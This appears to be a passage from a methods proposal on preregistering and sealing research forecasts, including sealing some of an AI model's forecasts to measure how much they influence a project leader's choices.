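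For small experiments, it is fair to object that record-keeping takes too much time. If a record takes an hour, it adds little to 16 person-months of work but takes four times as long as a 15-minute training run. For short runs, software can log the forecast, the model version and the computing time, and people can skip the rest. Some researchers argue that preregistration is pointless when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that cheap experiments make it easier to keep trying until one works, which is a reason to keep at least the automatic log.

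Keeping this record withholds very little advice from the leader, who reads the chances of passing before choosing. The main loss comes from sealing some forecasts to check the assistant's estimate of its influence. If that estimate is right, sealing the forecast lowers the detector's chance of passing from 58% to 44%. Sealing one in ten such forecasts would therefore lower the chance by an average of 1.4 percentage points per project. The overall loss would be smaller, because the people who don't join the detector can work on something else.

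Some advice shouldn't wait, such as a warning that the test answers have leaked into the training data. A colleague outside the project can read the sealed forecasts and pass on anything urgent. When the team compares results, it should still count projects that received such advice as sealed, because moving them to the unsealed group would leave the sealed group with only the projects that had no urgent problems.
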